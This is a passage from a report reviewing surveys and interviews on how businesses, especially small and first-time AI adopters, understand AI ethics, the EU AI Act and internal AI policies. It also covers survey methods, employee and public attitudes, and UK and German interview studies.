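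Of the firms that considered themselves affected by the Act, 70% expected at least one of their AI systems to count as high-risk and only 2% expected none. This is surprising because ChatGPT is by far the most common generative AI tool in the country's businesses. Firms that use only a chatbot may have answered that the Act did not affect them, which would leave mostly firms with recruitment or credit tools in this group. Or firms may overestimate how much the high-risk category covers.

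Larger companies report much more preparation. Poland Insight's *Companies in Poland Accelerate Adaptation to the AI Act* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which over 70% of medium and large Polish companies were taking action to meet the Act's requirements. KVK found that virtually none of the firms it counts as medium-sized, those with ten or more staff, were taking measures. The firms in the two surveys differ in size, and the countries may differ too. "Taking action" could also include asking a lawyer for a briefing.

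The Dutch and German surveys asked only about the AI Act, so they don't show whether ordinary managers have heard of ISO/IEC 42001, the OECD principles or any other voluntary framework. The figures from Baldwin and colleagues are for people in technical jobs. There is fair evidence that many small European firms know little about the AI Act, but much weaker evidence for any general claim about business managers and AI ethics frameworks.

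### The policies executives report

Bitkom also asked its 604 firms whether they had rules for using generative AI. In 2025, 23% did, 31% planned to introduce some and 16% ruled them out. Another 24% had not considered it (the report's text gives 36%, but that would take the total above 100%). These figures are a useful baseline for polls of executives, who tend to report more policies.

The consultancy Deloitte polled 100 US executives, including board members, partners and chief officers, in January 2024. It found that 49% of their organisations had guidelines on the ethical use of AI in place and 37% were nearly ready to introduce them, while 88% said they were taking measures to communicate the ethical use of AI to staff. At least 39 of the 100 therefore reported communicating about ethical use without having guidelines in place.

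In Deloitte's poll, 51% of companies with under $1 billion in annual revenue had guidelines, compared with 47% of larger ones. The overall figure is halfway between, so each group must have had about 50 members, and the gap amounts to two executives. The lower-revenue group could also include companies that aren't small, such as one with $900 million in revenue.

BSI, the British standards body, reported in October 2025 on two global polls of more than 850 senior business leaders. Twenty-four percent said their organisation had an AI governance programme. BSI sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, among other standards.

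The polling company Opinium surveyed 200 UK business leaders for the insurance broker and consultancy Gallagher in November and December 2025, as part of a larger international survey. Of the UK respondents, 42% had conducted ethical impact assessments and 39% had plans for responding to AI incidents. The announcement describes the respondents only as leaders from different sectors. It doesn't give a minimum firm size or mention whether their firms had to use AI. With 200 respondents, each figure could be about seven percentage points too high or too low even if the sample were random.

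Gallagher's *82% of respondents report positive impacts* (2026) found that 46% of the businesses surveyed worldwide had appointed an AI ethics officer. This alone shows that the sample is far from typical, since most firms have too few staff to spare anyone for such a post.

IBM's survey has the clearest eligibility rule. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the research company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives in September 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The executives came from six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

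Nearly all of them, 98%, said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, according to IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026). More specific questions produced much lower figures:

- 37% had a board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance
- 26% had a board committee dedicated to AI
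- 21% continuously monitored the risks of AI from suppliers and other third parties
- 13% required independent assurance or certification of third-party AI

The last two matter most for firms that buy their AI. A firm can assign responsibility for AI risk by adding a line to a director's job description, but monitoring suppliers takes ongoing work.

IBM's *Eight in Ten UK Businesses Struggle to Keep Pace with AI Governance* (2026) reports that 80% of UK executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Only 35% reported changing policy in response. The title is misleading because the survey covered large organisations, which make up a tiny share of UK businesses, and because a board may hear about incidents when its oversight is working. Nordqvist adds that a firm with an unchanged policy may still have responded by training staff or changing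 software.

These polls asked about quite different things, so their results do not form a ranking of who governs AI best:

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported having | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, 2025 | 604 German firms with 20 or more staff | Rules for using generative AI | 23% |
| BSI, 2025 | Senior business leaders worldwide | AI governance programme | 24% |
| Gallagher, 2025 | 200 UK business leaders | Ethical impact assessments | 42% |
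| Deloitte, 2024 | 100 US executives | Guidelines on ethical use of AI | 49% |
| IBM, 2026 | 3,221 executives at organisations with 1,000 or more staff | Board-level responsibility for AI risk | 98% |

BSI's figure is about as low as the German one, perhaps because a "governance programme" sounds more demanding than a set of rules.

### Why executive polls report more policies

Much of the difference could arise even if every respondent answered accurately, because large firms do more of almost everything connected with AI. In Bitkom's survey, 21% of firms with 20 to 49 staff gave employees access to generative AI, compared with 43% of firms with 500 or more. The figure for all firms was 26%, so a survey of only the largest would have overstated it by 17 points.

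Polling mostly AI users has a similar effect. Bitkom's figure of 23% with rules is a share of all firms, including the 64% that did not use AI. If every firm with rules used AI, then 23 of every 36 users, or 64%, had rules. The true share is probably lower, since some non-users will have rules that forbid AI. But a poll of AI users could still produce a figure twice as high as Bitkom's without contradicting it.

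Some polls seem to have surveyed almost only companies that use AI. In Deloitte's poll 84% of companies used AI, and in Gallagher's worldwide sample only 4% had not experimented with it, according to *AI Adoption Accelerates as Governance and Risk Lag* (2026). Firms that have never considered AI are common in the UK and EU figures but hardly appear in these samples.

All these sponsors sell something related to the answers, but this does not necessarily inflate the figures. A company that sells governance services benefits from finding that governance is poor, and the announcements from IBM, BSI and Gallagher all emphasise gaps. Sponsors probably have more influence by choosing the questions and the respondents, who tend to resemble their customers.

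Two polls on "agentic" AI, or systems that carry out multi-step tasks, show how much these choices can matter. Computer Weekly's *Three-quarters of UK IT leaders without strong AI governance plans* reports a survey for the software company Red Hat, in which 87% of UK IT decision-makers said they used agentic AI. In IBM's survey, only 35% of executives said they were running it in production. IBM owns Red Hat, and Censuswide carried out both surveys, but they covered different countries and job titles. A firm can also "use" an agent in a trial without running it in production.

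National figures from international polls can also be imprecise. In a survey IBM (2026) published in June, 62% of technology leaders in the UK and Ireland were accountable for systems they did not fully control. Only 130 of the 2,000 respondents came from those two countries, so the margin of error is at least eight percentage points.

The wording of a question can also raise the total. When a survey asks whether a statement is true, some people agree because it is easier than thinking it through, or because they assume the statement has some basis. This may have happened in Bitkom's 2024 survey, where 62% of firms agreed that the AI Act would bring legal certainty to developing and using AI, but only 24% had looked into the Act. At least 38% of firms therefore agreed with a claim about a law they had not examined. Some may have been repeating what they had read in the news, which is a reasonable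 basis for an opinion but doesn't show that they knew the Act.

A list of good practices can have a similar effect. Baldwin and colleagues asked managers of AI development which of five actions their company took to promote AI ethics, and between 52% and 60% chose each one. The only other answer in their results is "prefer not to say", so a manager whose company took none of the five actions may have picked the one closest to what it did.

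Social desirability bias is also likely, because few executives want to tell a pollster that their firm has no ethics policy. In Gallagher's worldwide survey, 93% of businesses said they understood AI risks "quite well" or "very well". The contrast with the 7% of Dutch entrepreneurs who were well informed about the AI Act suggests overconfidence, although the surveys covered different firms, and knowing a tool's risks is different from knowing the law on it. None of these polls compared the answers with company documents or tested what respondents knew, so they can't show how much of the 93% is exaggeration.

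### How a survey can detect false claims of knowledge

A survey can measure awareness by recognition or by recall. In a recognition question, respondents see the name of a document and say whether they have heard of it, so they can easily say yes when they haven't. In a recall question, such as "Which laws or guidelines, if any, apply to how your firm uses AI?", respondents have to supply the names themselves, and someone who has never heard of the AI Act is unlikely to guess its name.

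Recall questions, by contrast, understate what managers know. An owner may know that there is "an EU law about AI in hiring" but forget its name, so researchers coding the answers should accept a recognisable description. The recall question also has to come before any list of frameworks, because the list would give the answers away.

Another method is to put an invented framework in the list. Suppose 40% of managers say they have heard of ISO/IEC 42001 and 15% say they have heard of an "Aldermoor Code for Business AI", which does not exist. Everyone in the second group is wrong. If managers who don't know the ISO standard claim it at the same rate, the 40% consists of those who really know it, *t*, plus 15% of the rest:

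0.40 = *t* + 0.15 × (1 − *t*)

This gives *t* = 0.25 / 0.85, or about 29%. Awareness would then be 11 points lower than the survey's headline figure.

The correction works only if the invented name is about as tempting to claim as the real one. It will be too large if the name sounds so much like a real document that some respondents make an honest mistake, and too small if the name sounds so absurd that even people who exaggerate avoid it. A researcher can use several invented names to see whether the result depends on one of them, and should tell respondents afterwards which names were fake so that nobody goes looking for them.

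Baldwin and colleagues discarded 62 of the 200 complete responses they received through forums, for reasons such as duplicate answers and text that appeared to be AI-generated. Such checks remove careless or fraudulent respondents, but they don't catch a real manager who reads every question and falsely claims, out of politeness, to know the NIST framework.

Respondents can also guess the answer to a question that tests understanding, such as whether the AI Act requires a shop to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Surveys should therefore make "don't know" easy to choose, and several such questions would separate knowledge from luck better than one.

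## What employees and the public understand, compared with managers

Employees' and customers' views on AI ethics affect a firm new to AI, as well as managers' views. Employees often bring in the tools, and customers judge what the firm does with them.

In May 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) surveyed 1,070 workers at US firms with 2 to 499 staff. Of these, 19% said employees trying out tools on their own had mostly driven AI adoption at their firm, and 11% said guidance from the organisation had. Among the 750 small-business owners and operators in *Ipsos and U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation Survey Questionnaire* (Fwu and Cosar, 2026), 19% said staff had mostly driven adoption and 29% said the leadership had. Owners seem much more likely than workers to credit the leadership, although the two groups worked at different firms.

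Customers are most likely to notice AI in marketing, which is also where UK firms most often use it. According to Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 79% of US adults had recently seen adverts that looked AI-made. Nearly half (49%) viewed this use of AI negatively, and 19% positively.

### Whether employees know their employer's rules

Deloitte's *State of Ethics and Trust in Technology* (2023) surveyed more than 1,700 business and technical professionals. It found that 56% either said their company had no ethical principles for generative AI or were unsure whether it had any. Deloitte's press release, *Many Executives Uncertain if Their Organizations Have Ethical Standards for Generative AI* (2023), describes the same 56% as people who "don't know or are unsure", although the figure includes those who said there were none.

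A firm with no policy has to write one, while a firm that has a policy but hasn't passed it on to staff might only need to send an email. A survey of individual employees can't reliably tell these cases apart, because someone who answers "no" may never have seen the policy or may have forgotten it. A researcher would have to ask both managers and staff at the same firm.

Deloitte's 2023 figure is now mainly of historical interest, because generative AI had only just reached most workplaces then. In the 2024 survey, 27% of professionals reported "distinct" ethical standards for generative AI, according to The Consulting Report's *Deloitte’s Findings Emphasize Need for Ethical Standards in GenAI*. This doesn't show a decline from the 44% who must have reported principles in 2023, because a company that covers generative AI in its general technology principles might not count as having distinct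 standards.

A better measure comes from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which reports "no" and "don't know" separately (KPMG, 2025). It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, including more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of the employees, 34% said their organisation had a policy or guidance on using generative AI, 6% said it had a ban, 41% said it had neither and 19% didn't know. If everyone who answered yes or no was right, between 40% and 59% of employees worked under some rule.

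More recent surveys are less precise. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* (2026) found that 60% of 2,900 full-time UK workers either said their employer had no AI guidelines or weren't sure whether it did, down from 68% in 2025. Employers may have written more guidelines between the two surveys, or publicised existing ones better.

A US poll by SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 55% of workers reported no official AI policy. Quasa's *Survey* (2026) gives the sample as 1,686 workers and students, polled in July. The other published answers were that AI use was optional (34%), required (6%) or prohibited (5%). The four answers add up to 100%, so workers who didn't know had to guess or skip the question.

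| Survey | Who answered | Some policy, guidance or rule | None | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2023 | Business and technical professionals | 44% | 56% (with "unsure") | – |
| KPMG, 2024–25 | Workers in 47 countries | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Henley Business School, 2026 | Full-time UK workers | 40% | 60% (with "unsure") | – |
| SurveyMonkey, 2026 | US workers | 45% | 55% | Not among the published answers |

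Guessing can noticeably change a survey result. Gallup used to ask US employees whether their organisation had adopted AI without offering a "don't know" option, and in May 2025 44% said it had. Gallup added the option later that year, and HR Grapevine (2025) reports that 23% chose it and 40% said no, which leaves about 37% saying yes. Reported adoption therefore fell by seven points while AI use was spreading. Among staff without management duties, 26% didn't know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. If a quarter of ordinary staff don't know whether their employer uses AI, many presumably can't describe its AI rules either.

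These samples include many people at large organisations. In a Founder Reports survey, 59% of workers at companies with fewer than ten staff said there was no clear AI policy or weren't sure, compared with 44% of all respondents. However, 89% of respondents had used AI for work, so the sample is far from typical.

In KPMG's survey, 56% of employees who use AI said they had at some point used it at work without knowing whether this was allowed, and about half said they had put company information or copyrighted material into a public tool. Such behaviour was more common where employees reported a ban (67%) or a policy (56%) than where they reported neither (33%). Policies are unlikely to be the cause. Firms where staff already use AI heavily have more reason to write rules, and employees who know the rules are better able to recognise a breach. But the figures suggest that telling staff about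 a policy isn't enough to make them follow it.

### How worried executives and consumers are

EY's Responsible AI Pulse is the best-known comparison of executives and the public. *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reports that executives were on average about half as worried as consumers that companies would fail to follow responsible AI principles. For example, 58% of consumers and 23% of executives were concerned that organisations don't hold themselves accountable for negative uses of AI.

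EY surveyed 975 executives in 21 countries in March and April 2025. All had some responsibility for AI and worked at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. The consumers came from a separate survey of 15,060 people in 15 countries, according to EY's *How responsible AI can unlock your competitive edge*. Some of the gap could therefore reflect the different mix of countries.

The average for executives also combines roles with very different levels of concern. Across the principles, 53% of consumers were concerned, compared with 38% of chief executives and 23% to 28% of executives in other roles, such as finance and technology chiefs. In a small firm the owner usually does the chief executive's job and often deals with customers in person, so the gap between managers and consumers may be narrower there than EY's headline figure, though EY didn't survey any such firms.

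In the same survey, 72% of executives said their organisation had "integrated and scaled AI" in most or all initiatives. EY also reports that only a third of companies had proper protocols for all nine principles in its responsible AI framework, and that companies had strong controls for three of the nine on average. These two findings are hard to reconcile, because if a third of companies had strong controls for all nine, they alone would bring the average to three (⅓ × 9 = 3), and the other two-thirds would have none. Unless "protocols" means something weaker than "strong controls", it is more likely that about a third of companies have strong controls for any given principle, as 33% did for fairness and bias.

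Little of this applies to an early-stage firm. A company with a billion dollars in revenue can have a chief risk officer, and its "controls" may be software that monitors hundreds of systems. EY repeated the survey in August and September 2025 and found that, for each responsible AI measure, fewer than 2% of respondents had no plans to adopt it (*Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*, 2025). By contrast, more than half of entrepreneurs in KVK's Dutch survey had no plans to prepare for the AI Act.

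King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) is more useful for understanding smaller firms, although it covers only jobs. In April 2026, researchers put the same questions to 506 senior decision-makers at UK businesses with more than ten staff and to 2,000 members of the public, 1,215 of them workers. Among employers, 63% worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, compared with 69% of workers, a gap barely larger than sampling error would explain. The groups differed more in their expectations, with 54% of workers but 37% of employers thinking AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates. EY also found executives and consumers closest on job losses, so the small gap in worry may be specific to that issue.

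### Whether the public trusts businesses to use AI responsibly

Most Americans don't trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% over the same period. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025), a survey of 3,007 adults, found that only 3% trusted businesses "a lot".

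Gallup didn't define "responsibly", so one respondent may have been thinking of layoffs and another of fake product photos. The question was also about businesses in general, and someone who distrusts them may still be happy for a local accountant to use AI, particularly if the accountant explains what it does.

King's College London found that 48% of the UK public would rather avoid AI-based technologies, although 43% expected to use AI in future.

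Most employees accept some use of AI in managerial decisions such as hiring, promotion and pay. When KPMG asked how such decisions should be divided, the most popular answer, chosen by 45%, was 75% human and 25% AI. Another 29% preferred an even split, 14% wanted no AI involvement, and only 2% would leave the decisions entirely to AI. A firm that uses AI to help rank job applicants therefore wouldn't necessarily offend employees, but one that lets AI choose whom to hire probably would.

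### Which issues each group puts first

Employees and professionals name quite different issues, but much of the difference comes from the questions:

| Survey | Question | Named most | Lower on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acas (2025), 1,023 British employees | Biggest concern about AI at your workplace | Job losses (26%) | Errors (17%), data protection (11%) |
| Henley Business School, UK workers | Concerns about using AI at work | Becoming too dependent on it (42%) | Losing skills (35%), spotting errors and bias (28%) |
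| SurveyMonkey, US workers using AI at least weekly | Worries about using AI | Privacy or security (37%) | Ethics (26%), accuracy or usefulness (26%) |
| Deloitte, 2023, professionals | Most pressing ethical concerns with generative AI | Data privacy (22%) | Invented information (9%), job displacement (7%) |

When Acas, the UK's employment relations service, asked employees about AI in the workplace, their top concern was job losses. SurveyMonkey asked people what worried them about using AI themselves, and its published answers don't include job losses. Because the questions differ, the same person could put job losses first in one survey and privacy first in the other without contradicting themselves.

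Deloitte's percentages probably understate how many people were concerned about each issue. The report describes them as the share of respondents who put each issue in their top three, but they add up to about 100%, and three choices each would give about 300%. They look like shares of all the choices made. If so, and if everyone made three choices, about 66% of professionals chose privacy and 21% chose job displacement. The ranking stays the same, with job displacement second from last.

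Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) compares the public with corporate leaders more directly. In April 2026 the US non-profit surveyed 1,000 adults and 105 leaders of organisations with at least 500 staff. Both groups were most concerned about safety and security, and ranked misinformation and malicious use as the main safety threats.

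The public and corporate leaders disagreed more about what companies should pay for. Some 58% of the public wanted companies to spend more than 5% of their AI investment on supporting displaced workers, compared with 17% of leaders. While 64% of the public rated advance notice of AI-driven workforce changes as critical, only 27% of leaders said their company gave it. The survey included 105 leaders, so each of their percentages could be off by nine or ten points, which is not enough to close either gap. The public sample excluded people who neither used AI nor were interested in it, so it may understate opposition.

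Bias and loss of human contact are harder to compare. Henley combined bias with errors, and Acas and SurveyMonkey published no separate figure for bias. None of the four surveys in the table lists loss of human contact, although Deloitte's "authentic experiences" (8%), which concerns whether people can tell a human from a bot, partly covers it. The low profile of these two issues may reflect what the questionnaires asked more than what people care about.

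### Difference in concern and difference in knowledge

None of these surveys tested what customers or managers knew about AI ethics, and a customer who worries more than a manager about AI and privacy doesn't necessarily know more or less about it. The customer may have read the supplier's terms or only a headline. The manager may worry less because they know the firm's chatbot never receives customer records, or because they have never thought about privacy.

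Indirect evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI trust it more. In the Gallup surveys, the share of Americans who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, but trust in businesses' use of it fell in 2026. This makes it doubtful that unfamiliarity explains most of the distrust. However, KPMG found that people with AI training or education were almost twice as likely to trust and accept AI as people without it. Training may reassure people, or people who already like AI may be more willing to take a course.

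Training also does not guarantee careful use. In KPMG's study, 53% of employees with AI training said they regularly engaged critically with AI at work, for instance by checking its output, compared with 40% of those without training. But 63% of the trained group reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of the untrained group, and a difference remained after KPMG accounted for how often people used AI.

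The clearest gap in managers' knowledge is about what consumers think. In EY's survey, 63% of executives believed they were well aligned with consumers on AI, although they were about half as worried about it. The figure was 71% at companies that said they had fully integrated AI and 51% at those still doing so. A small firm can easily check this belief by asking a few customers how they would feel about an AI-drafted reply to a complaint.

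## Interviews with managers in small and first-time adopters

A survey records which answer a manager chose, but not what the manager meant by "ethical concerns" or "significant checking". In interviews, managers can explain what worries them about AI and how their firm came to use it. Both UK government studies of AI adoption included interviews, and a German master's thesis includes 20 interviews with people at small and medium-sized firms.

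### The firms behind the interviews

For the 2025 study, DSIT's researchers interviewed 100 firms that had answered the telephone survey and agreed to a second conversation. The interviews lasted up to an hour and took place between March and May 2025. The researchers deliberately included firms with no plans to use AI as well as firms that used it, and set targets for a spread of sizes and sectors.

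The group is varied but not typical. Firms with 50 or more staff make up 41 of the 100, compared with about 9% of the weighted survey. Information and communication firms make up 15, compared with about 5%.

DSIT uses words such as "most", "some" and "very few" to report how many interviewees held a view, without giving counts. Even exact counts wouldn't show what share of UK firms hold that view, because the interviewees were volunteers whom the researchers picked for variety. Interviews also vary in what they cover, so a manager who never mentioned bias may have had no view on it or may not have been asked.

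Quotations can also make a view look more common than it is. DSIT attributes three quotations on different subjects to a micro retail or distribution business in the West Midlands that uses AI. Since only six of the retail and distribution firms interviewed had fewer than 50 staff, the three quotations probably come from one or two people.

Interviews are much better at finding out which views exist. If 5% of firms held a certain view, and the interviewees were a random sample who all mentioned it when they held it, the chance of hearing it at least once in 100 interviews would be

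1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

With 20 interviews the chance falls to 64%. Interviewees aren't a random sample and don't mention everything they think, so these figures are only a rough guide. But a concern missing from 100 interviews is probably either rare or one that managers don't raise unprompted.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade carried out 50 follow-up interviews for the 2026 study. It also prepared seven case studies of firms that had adopted AI, including a hotel, a coach company and a small fashion retailer. These can show how a firm uses a tool, but not why other firms considered AI and rejected it.

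### What managers mean by "safe" use

When DSIT asked interviewees to define "safe" AI use, many talked about security. This usually meant data protection, although in construction and manufacturing it could also mean physical security. Some said safe use had to comply with regulation. Most said it needed human oversight, and a small business services firm defined it solely as "consistent monitoring of outputs".

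The question probably influenced these answers, because "safe" suggests security more than fairness. The managers might have talked about other things if the interviewer had asked what would be a wrong way to use AI.

Compliance is also a vague standard if managers don't know which rules apply. A manager at a mid-sized retailer had heard talk of government AI regulation, but said "currently there really isn't any". The UK has no general AI law like the EU's, but its data protection and equality laws apply when a firm uses AI on customers' records or job applications.

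DSIT learned more about managers' views on ethics by asking about risks, first in their own industry and then across society. For their own industries, managers mostly named data protection, inaccurate output and, where AI runs machinery, physical safety. Some mentioned job losses or a loss of creativity. For society, more of their concerns were ethical: loss of human contact, overreliance on AI, loss of human oversight and large-scale unemployment.

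Many of the managers expected significant job losses across the economy but not in their own industry. This can't be true of every industry, but it could be true for most of these managers if the losses are concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as customer service. They may also be judging their own industry from experience and other industries from the news. A manager who thinks AI's ethical problems happen elsewhere has little reason to write rules about them.

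Limited technical knowledge may have a similar effect. Even firms already using AI were often unclear about what kind of technology they had. A manager who doesn't know that their software learned from past data is unlikely to ask what that data contained.

### How these concerns compare with published principles

Managers' concerns match some of the principles in formal frameworks closely and others hardly at all:

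| Common principle | What UK managers said |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Client data and intellectual property must not leave the firm |
| Reliability and safety | Output must be accurate, and machinery must not hurt anyone |
| Accountability | The person using the tool is responsible for the result |
| Fairness | A question about bias in hiring |
| Transparency | No mention of telling customers that the firm uses AI |
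| Contestability | No mention of letting people challenge a result |

The overlap is greatest where a mistake would soon hurt the firm. A leaked client file or a wrong answer about a refund leads to a complaint. Fairness, transparency and contestability mostly protect other people, such as a job applicant who never learns that software ranked their CV.

The only manager DSIT quotes on bias worked at a very small retail or distribution firm. The manager wondered whether AI had any inherent bias in hiring, but expected a person to be involved too, "so you hope it'd be picked up". Someone reviewing one CV at a time probably wouldn't notice bias, because each ranking can look reasonable even if the software ranks women lower on average. The firm would have to compare results across many applicants to find it, and a small firm may have too few.

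Managers had thought more about accountability. In 2025 an architecture practice asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. According to Saxton, managers in the 2026 interviews held the human user responsible, "not the AI itself", and accepted that the company remained accountable for errors. The rule is clear and probably a good one for a drafting tool, but it leaves out the supplier, which has most of the duties for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

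Some managers also raised concerns that general frameworks cover only loosely. The manager of a small retail or distribution firm with no plans to use AI worried about losing personal service, which they considered an undervalued social side of the business. Someone at a small construction firm couldn't see what AI could do for it "without losing one of us doing it". The OECD's principle of inclusive growth and well-being could cover both worries, but it is written for whole economies, not for a firm of eight people where the job at risk belongs to a particular colleague.

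Not every small employer felt this way. In one of the West Midlands quotations, the speaker describes replacing manual work with AI to save money, and adds that "we also don't need that large amount of staff".

### How a firm decides to use an AI tool

DSIT's interviews describe different parts of the decision at different firms. Together, they suggest a typical sequence for an early-stage firm, though no single firm necessarily followed all of it.

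Adoption often starts with a fear of falling behind. Many adopters said they needed AI to stay competitive, and a manager at a very small transport firm said that "everyone seems to be using it". Most users surveyed said they had considered AI for about a year before deploying it. But interviewers asked them to answer to the nearest year, and the shortest time in the results is one year, so this group may include firms that decided within weeks.

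Someone at the firm then tried a tool, often by trial and error in micro and small firms. One very small information and communication firm called its approach "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary" and attributed this to its size. A small retailer that was planning to adopt AI said it would usually run a quick, cheap test before spending much money. Other firms gave a tool to selected staff first.

If the tool costs money, a director or owner considers the return, and this process was more formal in mid-sized and large firms. A manager at a medium-sized hotel or catering business said the owner would be more likely to approve a £50,000 purchase if it saved £100,000 over two years. At a medium-sized construction firm with no plans to use AI, the interviewee expected to propose a system and leave the financial decision to the managing director.

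A free chatbot, or an AI feature in software the firm already pays for, may never reach the director's review because there is no new spending to approve. This could be common, since 27% of AI users in the survey had spent nothing on AI in 2024. The review is often the first time anyone but the enthusiast looks at the idea, so a firm that skips it misses an obvious chance to ask whether the use is acceptable.

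Most firms buy a ready-made tool because they lack the knowledge or money to build one, and they may also lack the knowledge to judge what they are buying. A manager at a small firm in the manufacturing and agriculture group said, "You don't know if you're buying something fantastic or not". Some interviewees trusted widely used systems and big brands more, or assumed that developers had tested their systems rigorously. Reputation is a sensible starting point for a firm that can't run its own tests, but it is less useful for judging whether a tool suits a particular job. A chatbot that writes good adverts may still be bad at ranking applicants.

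Once the tool is in use, the person who uses it usually checks the output. Most interviewees said someone always reviewed what AI produced, but only a few firms had a set procedure, typically a checklist. A very small firm that used ChatGPT to write blog posts relied on the writer to know the subject well enough to proofread the draft. Proofreading should catch many factual errors, but it comes too late to settle whether the firm should have used AI for the task.

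An ethical question could come up at every stage, but interviewees mostly described practical ones:

| Stage | An ethical question that could come up | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries a tool | Is it acceptable to test it on real customers' data? | Worries about client data, which stopped some firms |
| A director considers it | Could staff or customers lose out? | Cost and return |
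| The firm chooses a supplier | What will the supplier do with our data? | Trust in familiar brands |
| Staff begin to use it | Which uses are off limits, and should customers know? | Very few written rules |
| The user checks the output | Could the results be unfair to someone? | Checks for accuracy and relevance |

Some businesses told DSIT that nobody oversaw their AI output. They tended to use AI rarely or to have adopted it only recently, and the output usually came from ChatGPT. A small construction firm said it used Copilot and ChatGPT only once a month, in a very basic way. But a large firm in the manufacturing and agriculture group also said of its time-saving tasks that "there is no oversight required".

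Whether that is careless depends on the task. A reworded meeting reminder doesn't need a checking procedure, but customer emails are riskier. In another of the West Midlands quotations, a respondent warns that AI "gets it wrong quite a lot of times" when it drafts emails and articles, which had caused trouble over refunds and false information. Firms may learn to check after a few such mistakes, which would explain why the ones without oversight were often new to AI. Another possible explanation is that new users start with trivial tasks.

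### Whether concerns stopped firms from using AI

Most businesses told DSIT that their concerns about trusting AI had not prevented or delayed its deployment. This is limited evidence about the effect of ethics on deployment, because the finding covers businesses in general, including those with no use for AI. The question was also about trust, so a manager could answer it without considering whether the use of AI was ethical.

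For a minority, concerns did affect the decision. Some firms said that worries about keeping client and customer data safe had prevented them from deploying AI. DSIT also lists a few other cases:

- Media reports of hacking or unreliable systems had put some businesses off.
- One business was less keen to deploy AI because a client had security concerns.
- One had looked into a new AI technology and was waiting to see whether it became reliable enough to justify the cost.
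- One transport firm had tried AI cameras on its trucks, found them unreliable and not extended them to more vehicles.

All of these are about security or reliability, but reliability can be an ethical matter too. The truck cameras were supposed to detect moving objects and people, so if they failed, a driver might not see a pedestrian. The firm had a good ethical reason to hold back, but if a survey had asked about "ethical concerns", it might well have said it had none.

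Ethical objections may also have their greatest effect before a firm has anything to deploy. Some interviewees with no plans to use AI, particularly in creative industries and businesses with a lot of customer service, feared it would make their product less distinctive or remove contact with customers. DSIT reports this as a reason for having no plans, not as a case of concerns affecting deployment. Their reasoning is partly commercial, since these firms sell personal service, but it seems closer to a refusal on principle than anything in the list above.

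Most managers had received no comments about AI from customers, clients or suppliers, and the comments they did get were usually positive. Some clients thought AI made a business look modern or hoped it would lower prices. Only a handful of firms reported negative comments. This is surprising given how few Americans in Gallup's surveys trust businesses to use AI responsibly, although these firms are outside the US. One possible explanation is that customers often don't know when a firm is using AI.

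### Internal rules and the help managers want

Very few businesses in DSIT's 2025 interviews had internal guidelines on using AI responsibly or ethically. Those that did mostly had rules on safe use or tips for getting good results. Some were writing a policy or thought one would be useful, but most had no plans for one. These findings also cover firms that don't use AI, many of which have no obvious need for a policy.

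Larger businesses were more likely to have a policy or to be working on one. A mid-sized retailer planning to adopt AI said it was updating its IT policies and considering AI as part of them. An IT policy is a convenient place for rules about passwords and client data, but an IT manager may not think to include a rule about telling customers when a chatbot is answering them.

The findings in 2026 were similar. Saxton quotes the government report as finding that responsible use was "typically informal and evolving", with no documented policy or governance in most cases. Several firms wanted to formalise their guidance soon. The apparent rise in interest since 2025 isn't good evidence of a trend, because the second study interviewed half as many firms, and possibly a different mix. In a very small firm, the owner's spoken instructions may be enough until someone new joins.

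Many managers, especially in smaller firms, wanted outside help, though some felt they didn't need it. DSIT names four common requests: guidance on ethical use and on protecting data, advice for their own sector, and a list of approved, reputable AI tools. The list would help managers who can't test software themselves, but they would still have to work out which tasks an approved chatbot is suitable for.

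Clark (2026) reports in *FSB Calls For AI “Model Cards” For Small Firms* that the Federation of Small Businesses, a UK membership body, has asked for AI model cards for small firms. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it shouldn't be used. A plain-language version could help managers who read it match a tool to a task.

According to Saxton, some interviewees in 2026 preferred "a recognisable external standard, certification, or accreditation mark", and some wanted the government to lead on standards. Saxton interprets this as a request for a clear list of things a firm should have in place, which Saxton's own framework also offers. The managers may equally have wanted a certificate to show clients, which would help their firm win business, whereas a list of approved tools would help it choose what to buy.

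Firms can already seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Perhaps the interviewees hadn't heard of it, or thought that their customers hadn't. An outside audit may also be excessive for a firm whose only AI is a chatbot subscription. The previous September, the government had published DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), on developing a market for independent checks of AI, but it evidently hadn't yet led to a mark that these managers recognised.

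### Small firms in Germany

German managers raised a wider range of ethical issues in interviews for Schumacher's (2024) master's thesis, *AI Adoption and Related Ethical Concerns*. Schumacher contacted 200 people and interviewed 20 of them by video in October and November 2023. All 20 worked at firms with fewer than 250 staff and some experience with AI, mostly with ChatGPT. Eleven of the 20 worked in business consulting and services, and nine were chief executives.

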